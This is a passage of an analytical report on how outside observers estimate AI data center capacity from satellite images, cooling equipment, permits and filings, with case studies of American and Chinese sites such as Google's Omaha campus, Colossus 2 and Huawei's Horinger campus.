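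Two hostile states with no agreement can still photograph each other's buildings, so construction may be the best evidence they can get regularly, even if chips would be better evidence in principle. Scher and Thiergart's report suggests the reverse, that watching data centers may be enough in situations that are not very adversarial, such as domestic regulation, and that chip tracking is more useful between rival states. The advice differs because by a rival they mean a state that has signed an agreement and is trying to cheat. That state has already consented to some inspection and has a reason to hide its buildings. A state that has signed nothing may have no reason to hide its buildings or to let anyone count its chips.

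Scher and Thiergart would use both methods, and public estimates already show how the methods can complement each other. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that the sites it then tracked held about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Satellite images alone could not have produced that percentage, because it also depends on an estimate of how many chips the manufacturers had shipped. The percentage suggests that most AI computing power was then in places Epoch AI had not yet mapped, though it doesn't show whether anyone was trying to hide them.

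## How computing capacity is estimated from images and filings

Since then Epoch AI has mapped many more sites, and on December 3, 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide. The 90% interval runs from 30% to 79%, so unmapped sites could hold between 21% and 70% of the total. Epoch AI calculates the percentage by dividing the sum of its site estimates by an estimate of all the AI chips that companies have installed, and either number could be wrong.

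Most single-site estimates start with someone counting cooling fans in a photograph. The method is public, and a government could apply it to better photographs.

### Finding the buildings

Analysts usually find a data center by learning its county or town from a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or another organization's database, then searching satellite images of that area. Epoch AI's researchers, for example, learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. After reading that some were in Madison County, they searched images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's buildings in New Albany, Ohio. If the images are inconclusive, they use AI tools to search for documents,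 which often give a more precise address.

Cooling units, rows of generators and a substation together usually confirm that a building is a data center. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. It is harder to know whether the chips inside are AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Epoch AI relies on what it knows about the owner, and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 to focus on buildings designed for AI.

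*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, estimates that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones. The Federation's analyst was less optimistic, saying that even sites of 50 to 100 MW or more can be hard to find without a known location. Both could be right, since recognizing a 10 MW data center in an image of the right industrial park is easier than finding it among all the buildings in a country. Epoch AI warns that the many sites under 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power.

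The share of the world's AI computing missing from Epoch AI's database is shrinking slowly. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI computing. By late November it covered 99 sites, but the share had risen by only about two percentage points. Companies kept installing new chips, and the researchers look for the largest sites first, so each new site tends to add less to the share. Most of the sites are in the United States, though Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad and has recently studied a Huawei data center at Horinger, in China.

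### Dating the stages

After locating a site, analysts compare images from different dates. Free Sentinel-2 images are frequent enough to date land clearing and roof construction, but analysts may have few of the sharper images that show cooling units being installed. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists five such images for a site where work began in 2021. If a cooling tower is absent from one image and present in the next, it was installed between the two dates.

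The date a data center starts operating is the hardest to determine, because workers install the chips indoors. Epoch AI assumed that Google's first Omaha building was running by April 8, 2024, because the roof had been on for six months and the equipment outside had looked complete for five. It dated the second building to November 2024, when the cooling towers looked just finished, but did not express confidence that the building was running until April 2025.

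Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses parked cars to help judge which buildings are running at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. In an image from September 26, 2025, many cars stood in neat rows beside the first of eight buildings, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second, so the researchers concluded that only the first was fully running. By March 24, 2026, the third and fourth buildings looked complete. But on April 22 Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 MW was operating at Abilene, about two buildings' worth, so the researchers estimated that the third and fourth would start in late May. An observer with only the images might have dated their start two months too early. Thermal images could reduce this error.

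Khazna announced progress at its data center in Ajman before images showed it. The company said on April 21, 2025 that the steel was complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground on the eastern side. By November 13 the roof was well advanced. The Federation's analyst used only free images, which also show two fenced construction yards at the site five months before Khazna announced the project. The images cannot confirm the planned capacity of 100 MW, which Khazna announced as 20 halls of 5 MW each. Outsiders will have little to check that figure against until the cooling units are in place.

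### From fans to megawatts

The chips can't run at full speed for long unless the cooling equipment outside removes their heat, so the capacity of that equipment limits how much power they can use. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that the group often has little direct information about a site's power and that cooling is a useful clue.

Floor area is an easier clue to measure. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates missing power figures with a machine learning model trained on sites of known capacity, using features such as floor area and climate. This may be good enough for a national estimate of emissions, but it is riskier for AI sites, because AI companies keep fitting more power into each square meter, so two halls of the same size can use very different amounts of power.

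To use the cooling equipment instead, an analyst identifies its type, counts the units and the fans on each one, and measures the fans' diameter and the unit's floor space. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts from these features how much heat one unit can remove. Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers have separate models. The remaining steps are simple arithmetic:

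IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead, a number above 1, corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which are not part of IT power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. Companies usually publish an annual average. Peak PUE, the ratio of facility power capacity to IT power capacity, tends to be a little higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other companies, unless it has better evidence. Google's average PUE in 2025 was 1.09.

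Google's Omaha site is a good place to check the arithmetic, because a permit document gives the amount of water that the cooling towers can circulate. In a close-up of one building, Epoch AI counted seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. It reports that its model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, and compares this with the permit's figure of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry measures cooling towers in tons. One ton corresponds to 3 gallons a minute of circulating water and 4,396 watts of heat, so:

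144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 MW

Epoch AI's estimate of 210.5 MW is within 1% of the heat removal calculated from the permit's total water flow. The draft permit from NDEQ (2025), Nebraska's environmental agency, gives that total as 144,480 gallons a minute for 14 towers in two buildings. Seven towers would circulate half as much water and remove about 106 MW of heat. Either Epoch AI's estimate covers both buildings, or its model was wrong by a factor of two and matched the permit figure by chance.

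The 210.5 MW cooling figure almost certainly covers both buildings. Epoch AI gives each building 79 MW of IT power, so half the figure, about 105 MW, implies an overhead of about 1.33. If the full figure applied to one building, the overhead would be about 2.7, which is implausible. Even 1.33 is a little high, because cooling capacity should fall between IT power and facility power, and the usual peak PUE for Google is 1.2. Epoch AI may have used a higher PUE here or allowed for spare cooling. The model's estimate of about 7.5 MW per fan is very close to the 7.6 MW or so that the permit implies.

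### From megawatts to chips

A similar formula converts power into a number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

The overheads cover the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking, and the other computing equipment in the hall. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, the overhead factors multiply to about 1.74. Each AI chip in those systems has a maximum power of about 1.2 kilowatts, so it accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that each Abilene building has 103 MW of IT power, which would support about 49,000 such chips. Its own count for the first building is 50,000.

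The researchers convert this to H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and dividing by the H100's, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That speed is for 8-bit numbers, a format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. An H100 does about half as many operations per second at 16 bits, which is why the earlier example of a 100-day training run used 10¹⁵. By this method, the first Abilene building has about 127,000 H100-equivalents.

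Often nobody outside the company knows which chips a hall contains. Epoch AI then guesses from its estimates of which chips the owner has bought, allowing three months between sale and installation. For a Google data center that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of two recent generations of Google's own chips. This method risks circular reasoning because some chip ownership figures come from estimates of data centers. For example, Epoch AI estimated how many chips xAI owns by studying xAI's data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only the ownership figures that don't depend on data center estimates.

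The guess about chips can matter more than the estimate of power. Epoch AI gives all five of Google's actual and expected buildings at Omaha the same IT power but very different amounts of computing:

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
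| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

The third building has almost three times the computing capacity of the first, and the fifth would have ten times as much. Google could also replace the old chips in the first building with new ones, and the cooling towers outside might not change.

### How large the errors are

According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on settings such as fan speed. Epoch AI's researchers have not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases they obtained the actual cooling capacity, and the estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases they compared the model's results with another figure, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

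However, the largest error was initially bigger, and the researchers adjusted the model partly to fit those reference figures. The range from 77% to 118% therefore comes from sites used to adjust the model, and the error at a new site could be larger. For the three Omaha buildings now running, estimated at 237 MW, Epoch AI's general margin of a factor of 1.4 gives a range of about 170 to 330 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. When an analyst adds up many sites, the errors partly cancel, unless they share a cause, such as a wrong assumption about which chips a company bought.

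Colossus 2, in Memphis, was a better test of the model. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers there in an image from September 8, 2025 and worked out that they could support 200 MW. SpaceX's securities filing later put the site's first cluster at about 210 MW. Musk had already posted about the cluster, so the test was not blind, but the researchers did not have the filing's precise figure at first.

In January 2026, Elon Musk claimed that xAI's Colossus 2 site had reached 1 GW, but Epoch AI estimated that it had only about 350 MW of cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that this was too little to run the announced 550,000 chips at full power, even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW by May. Its later figures of 490 MW of IT power in early April and 946 MW in mid-June suggest that total facility power passed 1 GW between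 those dates.

The method failed badly at Fairwater, Microsoft's data center in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's researchers mistook the fans there for cooling towers, which remove a lot of heat by evaporating water, and the model gave 1.5 GW. The equipment was actually air-cooled condensers, which blow air past hot pipes without evaporating water, so each fan removes much less heat. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* reports that Fairwater has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6 meters) across. If each removed as much heat as one of Google's fans in Omaha, the total would be about 1.3 GW, close to the mistaken figure.

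The researchers caught the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, so floor area is a useful check even if it gives a poor estimate. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the building's IT power at 369 MW, about a quarter of the first result, and does not list the cooling model among its sources. A government that already suspected its rival of building a 1.5 GW site might not have rechecked the figure.

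Work on the cooling system can also distort capacity estimates. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts xAI's first Memphis site at 340 MW of IT power in July 2025, but at only 268 MW in September, when the company had removed some chillers and was adding large cooling towers to replace them. The estimate was back at 340 MW by November. A foreign analyst might have thought in September that a fifth of the chips had been removed. Anthropic, which rented the whole site in May 2026, said it had more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, roughly in line with the higher figure.

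The model doesn't work for some buildings, including those of Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as companies fit more power into each building. But Amazon owns the second-largest site in the database by IT power, so this is not a minor exception.

Even a correct estimate of capacity gives only an upper limit on actual use. Sites in the database typically use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

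### What filings add and where they mislead

Filings may describe buildings that don't exist yet and so can't appear in images. For American sites, the most useful filing is often the air quality permit for the backup generators. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site in a power cut, so their total capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak power demand. But some companies install far fewer, increasingly so at the largest AI sites, and an analyst who assumed full backup would then underestimate peak demand.

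The permits for Google's Omaha site do not name Google. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy gave notice of an operating permit for Westwood Solutions LLC. An outsider could link Westwood to Google through the local press, since 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha* identified Westwood as Google's representative in a request for the city to rezone another 187 acres next to the site.

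The Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC* describes a further proposed permit that would let the company add 76 large emergency generators and 24 cooling towers with two fans each. If those towers are additional to the first 14 and the same size, they could remove about 360 MW of heat. That would support about 270 MW of IT power, assuming the same overhead as the existing buildings. The three later buildings in Epoch AI's timeline total 237 MW. That timeline relies mainly on images of cleared land for the fourth and fifth buildings, so the permit is useful additional evidence about how far Google plans to expand.

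Epoch AI also uses other documents, such as a tax agreement for the Goodnight data center of Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site. For Abilene's second building, it used December 24, 2025, the expected completion date for four data halls in a construction filing with the state of Texas, and checked that the images were consistent with that date.

Filings describe plans that may not be carried out for years. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, found a Texas air permit filing for a site named Frontier that listed 620 gas engines totaling about 2.58 GW. Images from April 2026 showed five of the site's buildings under construction but no visible generating equipment.

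Fairwater's schedule has changed repeatedly. Microsoft paused work on the second phase in January 2025. In November 2025, based on construction progress and permit applications, Epoch AI forecast that the whole site would be running by September 2027. By May 2026, Microsoft was regrading the land for a new design with nine buildings, and Epoch AI had moved its forecast to May 2028. The regional grid operator had been planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft demand in the area in 2026, about four times the IT power of the one building that Epoch AI counts as running.

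Companies can also drop a project after construction starts. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI withdrew from a planned expansion at Abilene. A rival that counted every filing as future capacity would overestimate how much companies will build. That error is probably more dangerous than underestimating if the rival is deciding whether to be alarmed.

Colossus 1, by contrast, had far more equipment on site than its paperwork allowed. The Federation's study dates xAI's permission for 15 gas turbines to 2024, but the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* reports that in August 2024 the county health department told the law center it had no permits for the site, although turbines were already there. xAI did not apply for a permit until January 2025. After the law center obtained photographs of 35 turbines that April, the mayor said that only 15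 were running, but thermal images from April 24 showed more than 30 running. A satellite image from the day before the county approved the permit in July still showed at least 24 turbines, according to a press release from the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025). The law center was campaigning against the turbines and later took xAI to court over others in Mississippi, but its counts are based on photographs that other people can check.

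An analyst who counted only the grid connections at Colossus 1 would have missed more than 100 MW of the power it probably needed, much of which the turbines could supply. The local utility had published an annotated satellite image showing a planned capacity of 150 MW for one new substation. A third substation looked about the same size, so the Federation's analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, and the utility stated the same figure for the additional supply. With 8 MW from an older substation and 142 MW from the first new one, the grid connections came to 300 MW. But 340 MW of IT power implies roughly 410 to 480 MW of facility power at the usual ratios.

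### Six estimates for one building

Each kind of evidence has different weaknesses, so Epoch AI compares as many kinds as it can. At Abilene, where substations, chillers and gas turbines are all visible, it has six estimates of facility power per building, some from direct reports of the site's power and others from the cooling and chip models. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. Across eight buildings, the range is about 1.1 to 1.5 GW, a difference of 400 MW, which is larger than the entire IT capacity of Colossus 1.

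In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined 618 MW. That is 103 MW each, the IT power per building that Epoch AI was already using. Crusoe had published the same figure earlier, so the match shows that two companies with direct knowledge agreed, but is little evidence of how close an estimate from photographs alone would have come.

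At the same ratio of facility power to IT power, the lowest of the six estimates would have meant about 97 MW of IT power per building and the highest about 133 MW, so the errors would have ranged from 6% too low to 29% too high. An analyst studying a site whose owner published nothing would have no statement like Oracle's to narrow that range.

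## What the method shows about China

Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that comes close to being such a site. Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from November 2026, estimates that the company runs about 81,000 H100-equivalents there (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000), roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

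### From rooftops to chips

Builders began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, demolishing villages to make room for three zones that Epoch AI calls West, South and North. The zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings, and the main visible difference is the cooling equipment. In an image from August 2026, two South buildings have many cooling towers and chillers on their roofs. One North building has three towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor has no visible cooling at all. The cooling equipment had not changed for at least six months, so the North buildings were probably not just waiting for more. Modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the average server, so Cottier and Bye left the North zone out.

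An analyst watching the land clearing in 2023 could not have made this distinction. In February 2025, one South building was complete except for some of its cooling towers.

That left two West and two South buildings, and the cooling model gave them 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's page in the database, reduces this to 216 MW by multiplying each building's power by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district. But according to the Digital China Summit (2026), the district has roughly 50 large data centers, with owners including China Mobile and big state-owned banks. The share of racks in use across all of them is poor evidence of how full Huawei's AI buildings are. If Huawei has filled all its racks, the campus has about a third more computing capacity than Epoch AI estimates.

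Epoch AI used several signs to judge which buildings were running. A satellite's camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored ghosts in the image. Epoch AI saw these above Building 1 in June 2025, and what looked like water vapor above its cooling towers in March 2026. That March, Building 4 had cooling towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it. By May 12, 2026, its fans were moving and cars were parked in front. Epoch AI uses the date of that image as Building 4's start date, so the building may have started up to two months earlier. Moving fans show that the cooling is on, but not how many servers it is cooling.

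Building 5 was running by August. Building 2 looked finished but showed no sign of operating. In September the local government announced a completed acceptance filing for Building 2, so Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers and expects the building to start running in late December. The three running buildings together have 170 MW.

Huawei's documents describe the campus's servers as suited to training and running large models. Cottier and Bye estimated which chips the servers contained by assuming that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, according to figures Huawei has disclosed.

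| Step in the estimate | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings likely to hold AI chips | Two in the West zone, two in the South | Images of cooling equipment; Huawei's documents |
| Cooling capacity, as IT power | 286 MW | Images and the cooling model |
| Share of racks in use | About 76% | Reported figure for the whole district |
| Buildings in operation | Three, with 170 MW | Images and a local announcement |
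| Type of chip | Mostly 910C | Estimates of Huawei's sales |
| Speed of a 910C | 0.76 of an H100 | Huawei's disclosures |

Errors in the power estimate could explain only part of the fourfold interval. Epoch AI's usual margin of a factor of 1.4 would give a range of about 58,000 to 113,000. The chips and the occupancy rate presumably account for much of the rest. Companies have not disclosed exact sales for most AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates those too. It estimates that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million 910B and 910C chips by March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives 507,000 Ascend chips for 2024 and a forecast of 805,000 for 2025. These figures are compatible if Huawei sold about 200,000 in early 2026. However, they agree only on the national total, and Huawei also sells chips to other companies.

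The finding that Horinger is far behind Colossus 2 is much more certain than the exact ratio. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have had only about 12% of Colossus 2's capacity at the time of the comparison. Epoch AI later raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers the central estimate of the ratio from 7% to about 5.5%, although nothing had changed at Horinger.

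A comparison in megawatts would have made Horinger look stronger, because Huawei's chips do much less work per watt than Nvidia's. Horinger's 170 MW is nearly 14% of Colossus 2's 1,246 MW, but by these estimates it has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2.

### Ulanqab and the problem of unknown chips

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two other campuses likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 350 kilometers from Beijing, and belongs to VNET, which rents out data centers. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates its computing capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents and its power at 221 MW.

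The evidence there is weaker. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as both the owner and the user of the chips, but marks both as "speculative". It also assumed that each building started operating three months after its structure was complete, whereas at Horinger it looked for moving fans.

It also assumes that the chips are Huawei's 910C. That is a reasonable guess for a Huawei campus, but ByteDance could have several suppliers. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules, would give a very different answer. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that a site with H20s has 32,000 H100-equivalents on 169 MW. At that ratio, the VNET campus would have about 42,000 H100-equivalents. With chips like those in Colossus 2, it would have about 260,000, or six times as many.

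Epoch AI's figures for Zhangbei show how much such a guess can matter. Its *Satellite Explorer* lists the site at 66,000 H100-equivalents on 85 MW, using an image from the same week of December 2025 as the latest image behind the other estimate. One estimate has twice the computing capacity of the other on half the power. The image also suggests that some chillers were not running, because their fan holes held snow that warm air from a working unit would have melted.

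Smuggling makes the high case for a Chinese site plausible. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total. No public sales record would show which buildings received the smuggled chips.

Local electricity statistics are a useful check on Ulanqab as a whole. Caixin Global's *How a windswept city in north China became an AI powerhouse* (2026) reports that the city's data services used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 MW and 85% more than a year earlier. The VNET campus at full load, including cooling, would account for at most a third of that, so other sites used most of the electricity. People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), a report from the state news agency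 Xinhua, forecasts 9 billion kilowatt-hours for the whole year, up from 4.3 billion in 2025. A local official counted 22 computing projects under construction in one development zone. These figures describe the growth of the whole cluster well, but they combine AI with ordinary cloud services.

Company announcements are less reliable. In August 2026 the Chinese energy company Envision opened its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, and Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported the company's claims of 2 GW of planned capacity and support for a million AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*, apparently about the same project, reported a first delivery of 120 MW. At Horinger's ratio of about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 120 MW would run about 80,000 Ascend chips, so an American official who took the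 million at face value would overestimate what the first delivery could run by a factor of about 12.

### Three ways to count a country

National estimates vary even more than estimates of single sites. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in September, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) counted more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with a combined capacity of over 24 GW. They put the United States at 56 GW. They also found that published estimates of China's capacity differed by a factor of 15. One reason is that ByteDance, which they think occupies about a fifth of the country's data center capacity, is private and files no annual report with American regulators. Several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares either, and most of the original sources are in Chinese.

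Energy Connects' *Rystad* reports an estimate by the consultancy Rystad Energy that puts China's data center capacity at 32 GW for the end of 2025 and 40 GW for 2026. Chinese officials count racks instead, and CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) cites an official total of more than 13.73 million at the end of 2025. If each is the standard 2.5-kilowatt rack used in Chinese statistics, the total is about 34 GW, close to Rystad's 32 GW.

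These totals cover data centers of every kind, and Everlyn and colleagues have not yet estimated AI capacity separately. They describe an industry with many empty halls but a shortage of AI capacity, because landlords built much of the older space for small customers. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, counted 633 large data centers in China in 2023 but only 60 "intelligent computing" centers, the Chinese term for sites meant for AI.

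ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts chips instead, adding up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The author's colleague got nearly the same number by working backward from the needs of Chinese AI models. The agreement is encouraging, although both estimates involved a great deal of guesswork.

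About a million of the 2.8 million are outside China, so even perfect satellite coverage of Chinese territory would miss more than a third of the computing that Chinese companies can use. The 1.8 million or so inside China would need about 3.8 GW at Horinger's ratio, or roughly a sixth of the 24 GW that Everlyn and colleagues counted. That share is rough because the chips differ and the two estimates have different dates. But it shows that an analyst who treated a national data center total as AI capacity could greatly overestimate that capacity.

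Official AI figures are in petaflops (10¹⁵ operations per second). China's official total of 1.59 million petaflops for the end of 2025 equals about 1.6 million H100s if measured at 16 bits, but only 800,000 if measured at 8 bits, where an H100 is twice as fast. The 16-bit figure is closer to ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, but Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* used the 8-bit rate of two petaflops per H100 for a center in Xinjiang.

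Even two official totals for mid-2026 differ. The industry ministry's figure, on the Digital China Summit (2026) website, is about 2.2 million petaflops, while Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes the head of a national data institute as saying 2.4 million.

### What each country publishes

China does not keep most of this construction secret, because local governments want investors and companies want customers. Xinhua's *N China's Hohhot drives green computing power with data center construction* (2026) is a set of dated drone photographs of Horinger, including a bank's data center under construction and a wind and solar station that supplies the cluster. Analysts took a DeepSeek job advertisement for an engineer in Ulanqab as a hint of a new data center, and Bloomberg reported that the company was planning 1 GW there.

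Some Chinese documents describe data center projects in detail. Blackridge Research's *China's Data Center Industry* describes a project record from Guangdong province that names the builder and gives the floor area, number of racks, power per rack and planned construction dates. Tenders can also help estimate how much computing Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, and ChinaTalk has used them to do this.

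The kind of document that American analysts rely on at home, such as an air permit listing each backup generator, is harder to find in China. Epoch AI used satellite images, company disclosures and estimates of chip supply for its Horinger timeline, but no environmental permits. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese operators tend not to disclose the specifications or performance of their AI clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) treated its data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds and left China out of a chart of planned expansion through 2030 because it had too little information.

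The difference in openness matters most for future buildings. At Google's Omaha site, outsiders can use permits to estimate their cooling. At Horinger, only Building 6 was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI projected that it would open in February 2028, based mostly on how long earlier buildings took. One report suggests that the campus could grow to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI calls that phase unconfirmed. The United States could know about the current buildings and still have little idea whether the campus will grow to dozens.

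American data centers are easier for Chinese analysts to study than Chinese ones are for Americans, because anyone can read the permits and securities filings for American sites or use Epoch AI's database. Nvidia also discloses more about its chip sales than Huawei does, which makes estimates of American computing capacity from megawatts more reliable. Public sources therefore give China an earlier and clearer view of American plans than the United States gets of China's.

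## Whether a site's capacity reveals what it is used for

Analysts in either country can estimate a site's capacity without knowing what its chips are doing. The evidence is strongest on whether a site exists, and gets progressively weaker on whether it is running, who is using it, and whether they are training a frontier model there.

Outsiders know about as much about Colossus 2 as about any giant site. Satellite images confirm that it exists. Epoch AI dates its first operation to October 2025, based on images of gas turbines that looked connected, a securities filing and Elon Musk's posts. Epoch AI identified the site's three users from company announcements, but it does not say how the chips are divided among them or list any models they have trained there.

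There is less evidence of what the Horinger site is used for. Spinning fans show that three buildings are operating, but Huawei's documents describe the servers as suited to both training and running large models, which covers almost everything an AI data center does.

### What heat can show

Thermal images are most useful for judging whether a site is running. In December 2025, SatVu released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. A bitcoin mine is a data center whose computers earn cryptocurrency by solving numerical puzzles. SatVu did not name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a Space.com article, notes that Riot Platforms runs a 700 MW mine in the town. At a resolution of 3.5 meters, an analyst can tell which chillers, transformers and electrical yards are working.

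SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), which is marketing aimed at investors, claims that heat often shows a site has started up days or weeks before the owner announces it. The Rockdale image does little to support this. SatVu's first satellite failed in December 2023, so the company probably took the picture about two years before releasing it.

Its replacement, HotSat-2, has provided a better example. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the satellite imaged the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on April 25, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products from domestic crude. Two days is a short lead, and the refinery's purpose was already known.

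A bitcoin mine and an AI data center that each draw 700 MW give off about the same amount of heat. SatVu's chief executive, Anthony Baker, says HotSat-2 can measure "what is operating, what's idle" and how those patterns change over time. That reasonably describes what a thermal camera can do, and it doesn't include identifying what the computing is for.

An analyst could also try to estimate a site's load from its surface temperatures, but the estimate depends on the type of cooling. Cooling towers remove much of their heat by evaporating water, so their surfaces should stay cooler than those of an air-cooled site with the same load. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones, mainly to find out when a site is operating and what equipment it has.

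An observer can usually rule out a bitcoin mine by finding out who owns the site. It is much harder to tell one kind of AI work from another.

### Owners and tenants

The company that owns a data center's chips is often not the one using them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Rental arrangements for particular sites are often secret, so Epoch AI says that even with a perfect analysis of a data center, it sometimes can't tell who the users are or how much of the site each one has.

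This makes ownership a poor guide to which developer is ahead. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI (then called xAI) had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at its two Colossus sites, which were among the largest in the world. But Epoch AI estimates that it probably ranked only fifth among leading developers in computing used, with about 615,000 H100-equivalents in total. OpenAI, which owned almost no chips, probably ranked first with about 1.7 million.

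A site's user can also change without any construction. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A foreign government watching Colossus 1 to follow xAI's progress would have had to learn from the news that Anthropic was now using the site.

Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI developers with the most computing power together had less than half of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. Smaller developers and cloud customers used some of the rest, and some ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see online. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that Meta divided its computing about equally between recommender systems and frontier AI. A large Meta hall full of AI chips could therefore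 be running Instagram's video recommendations instead of frontier AI.

This uncertainty may shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding computing power faster than the rest of the industry, so it should become safer to guess that one of them is using a new giant site. That guess is already more likely to be right for the largest campuses than for an average AI data center.

### Training, experiments and inference

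Suppose an observer learns that OpenAI is using a particular site. The company divided its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference for its customers, Epoch AI estimates from reported figures. Other developers divide theirs differently. Epoch AI has compiled figures for three of them, using press reports for Anthropic and stock market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai:

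| Developer | Period | R&D computing | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The last column shows R&D as a share of the two computing costs combined. Based on these shares, identifying a site's user seems worthwhile, since a site rented by a developer with few customers is probably used for R&D. But the figures cover whole companies, and a company can serve customers from one building and do R&D in another.

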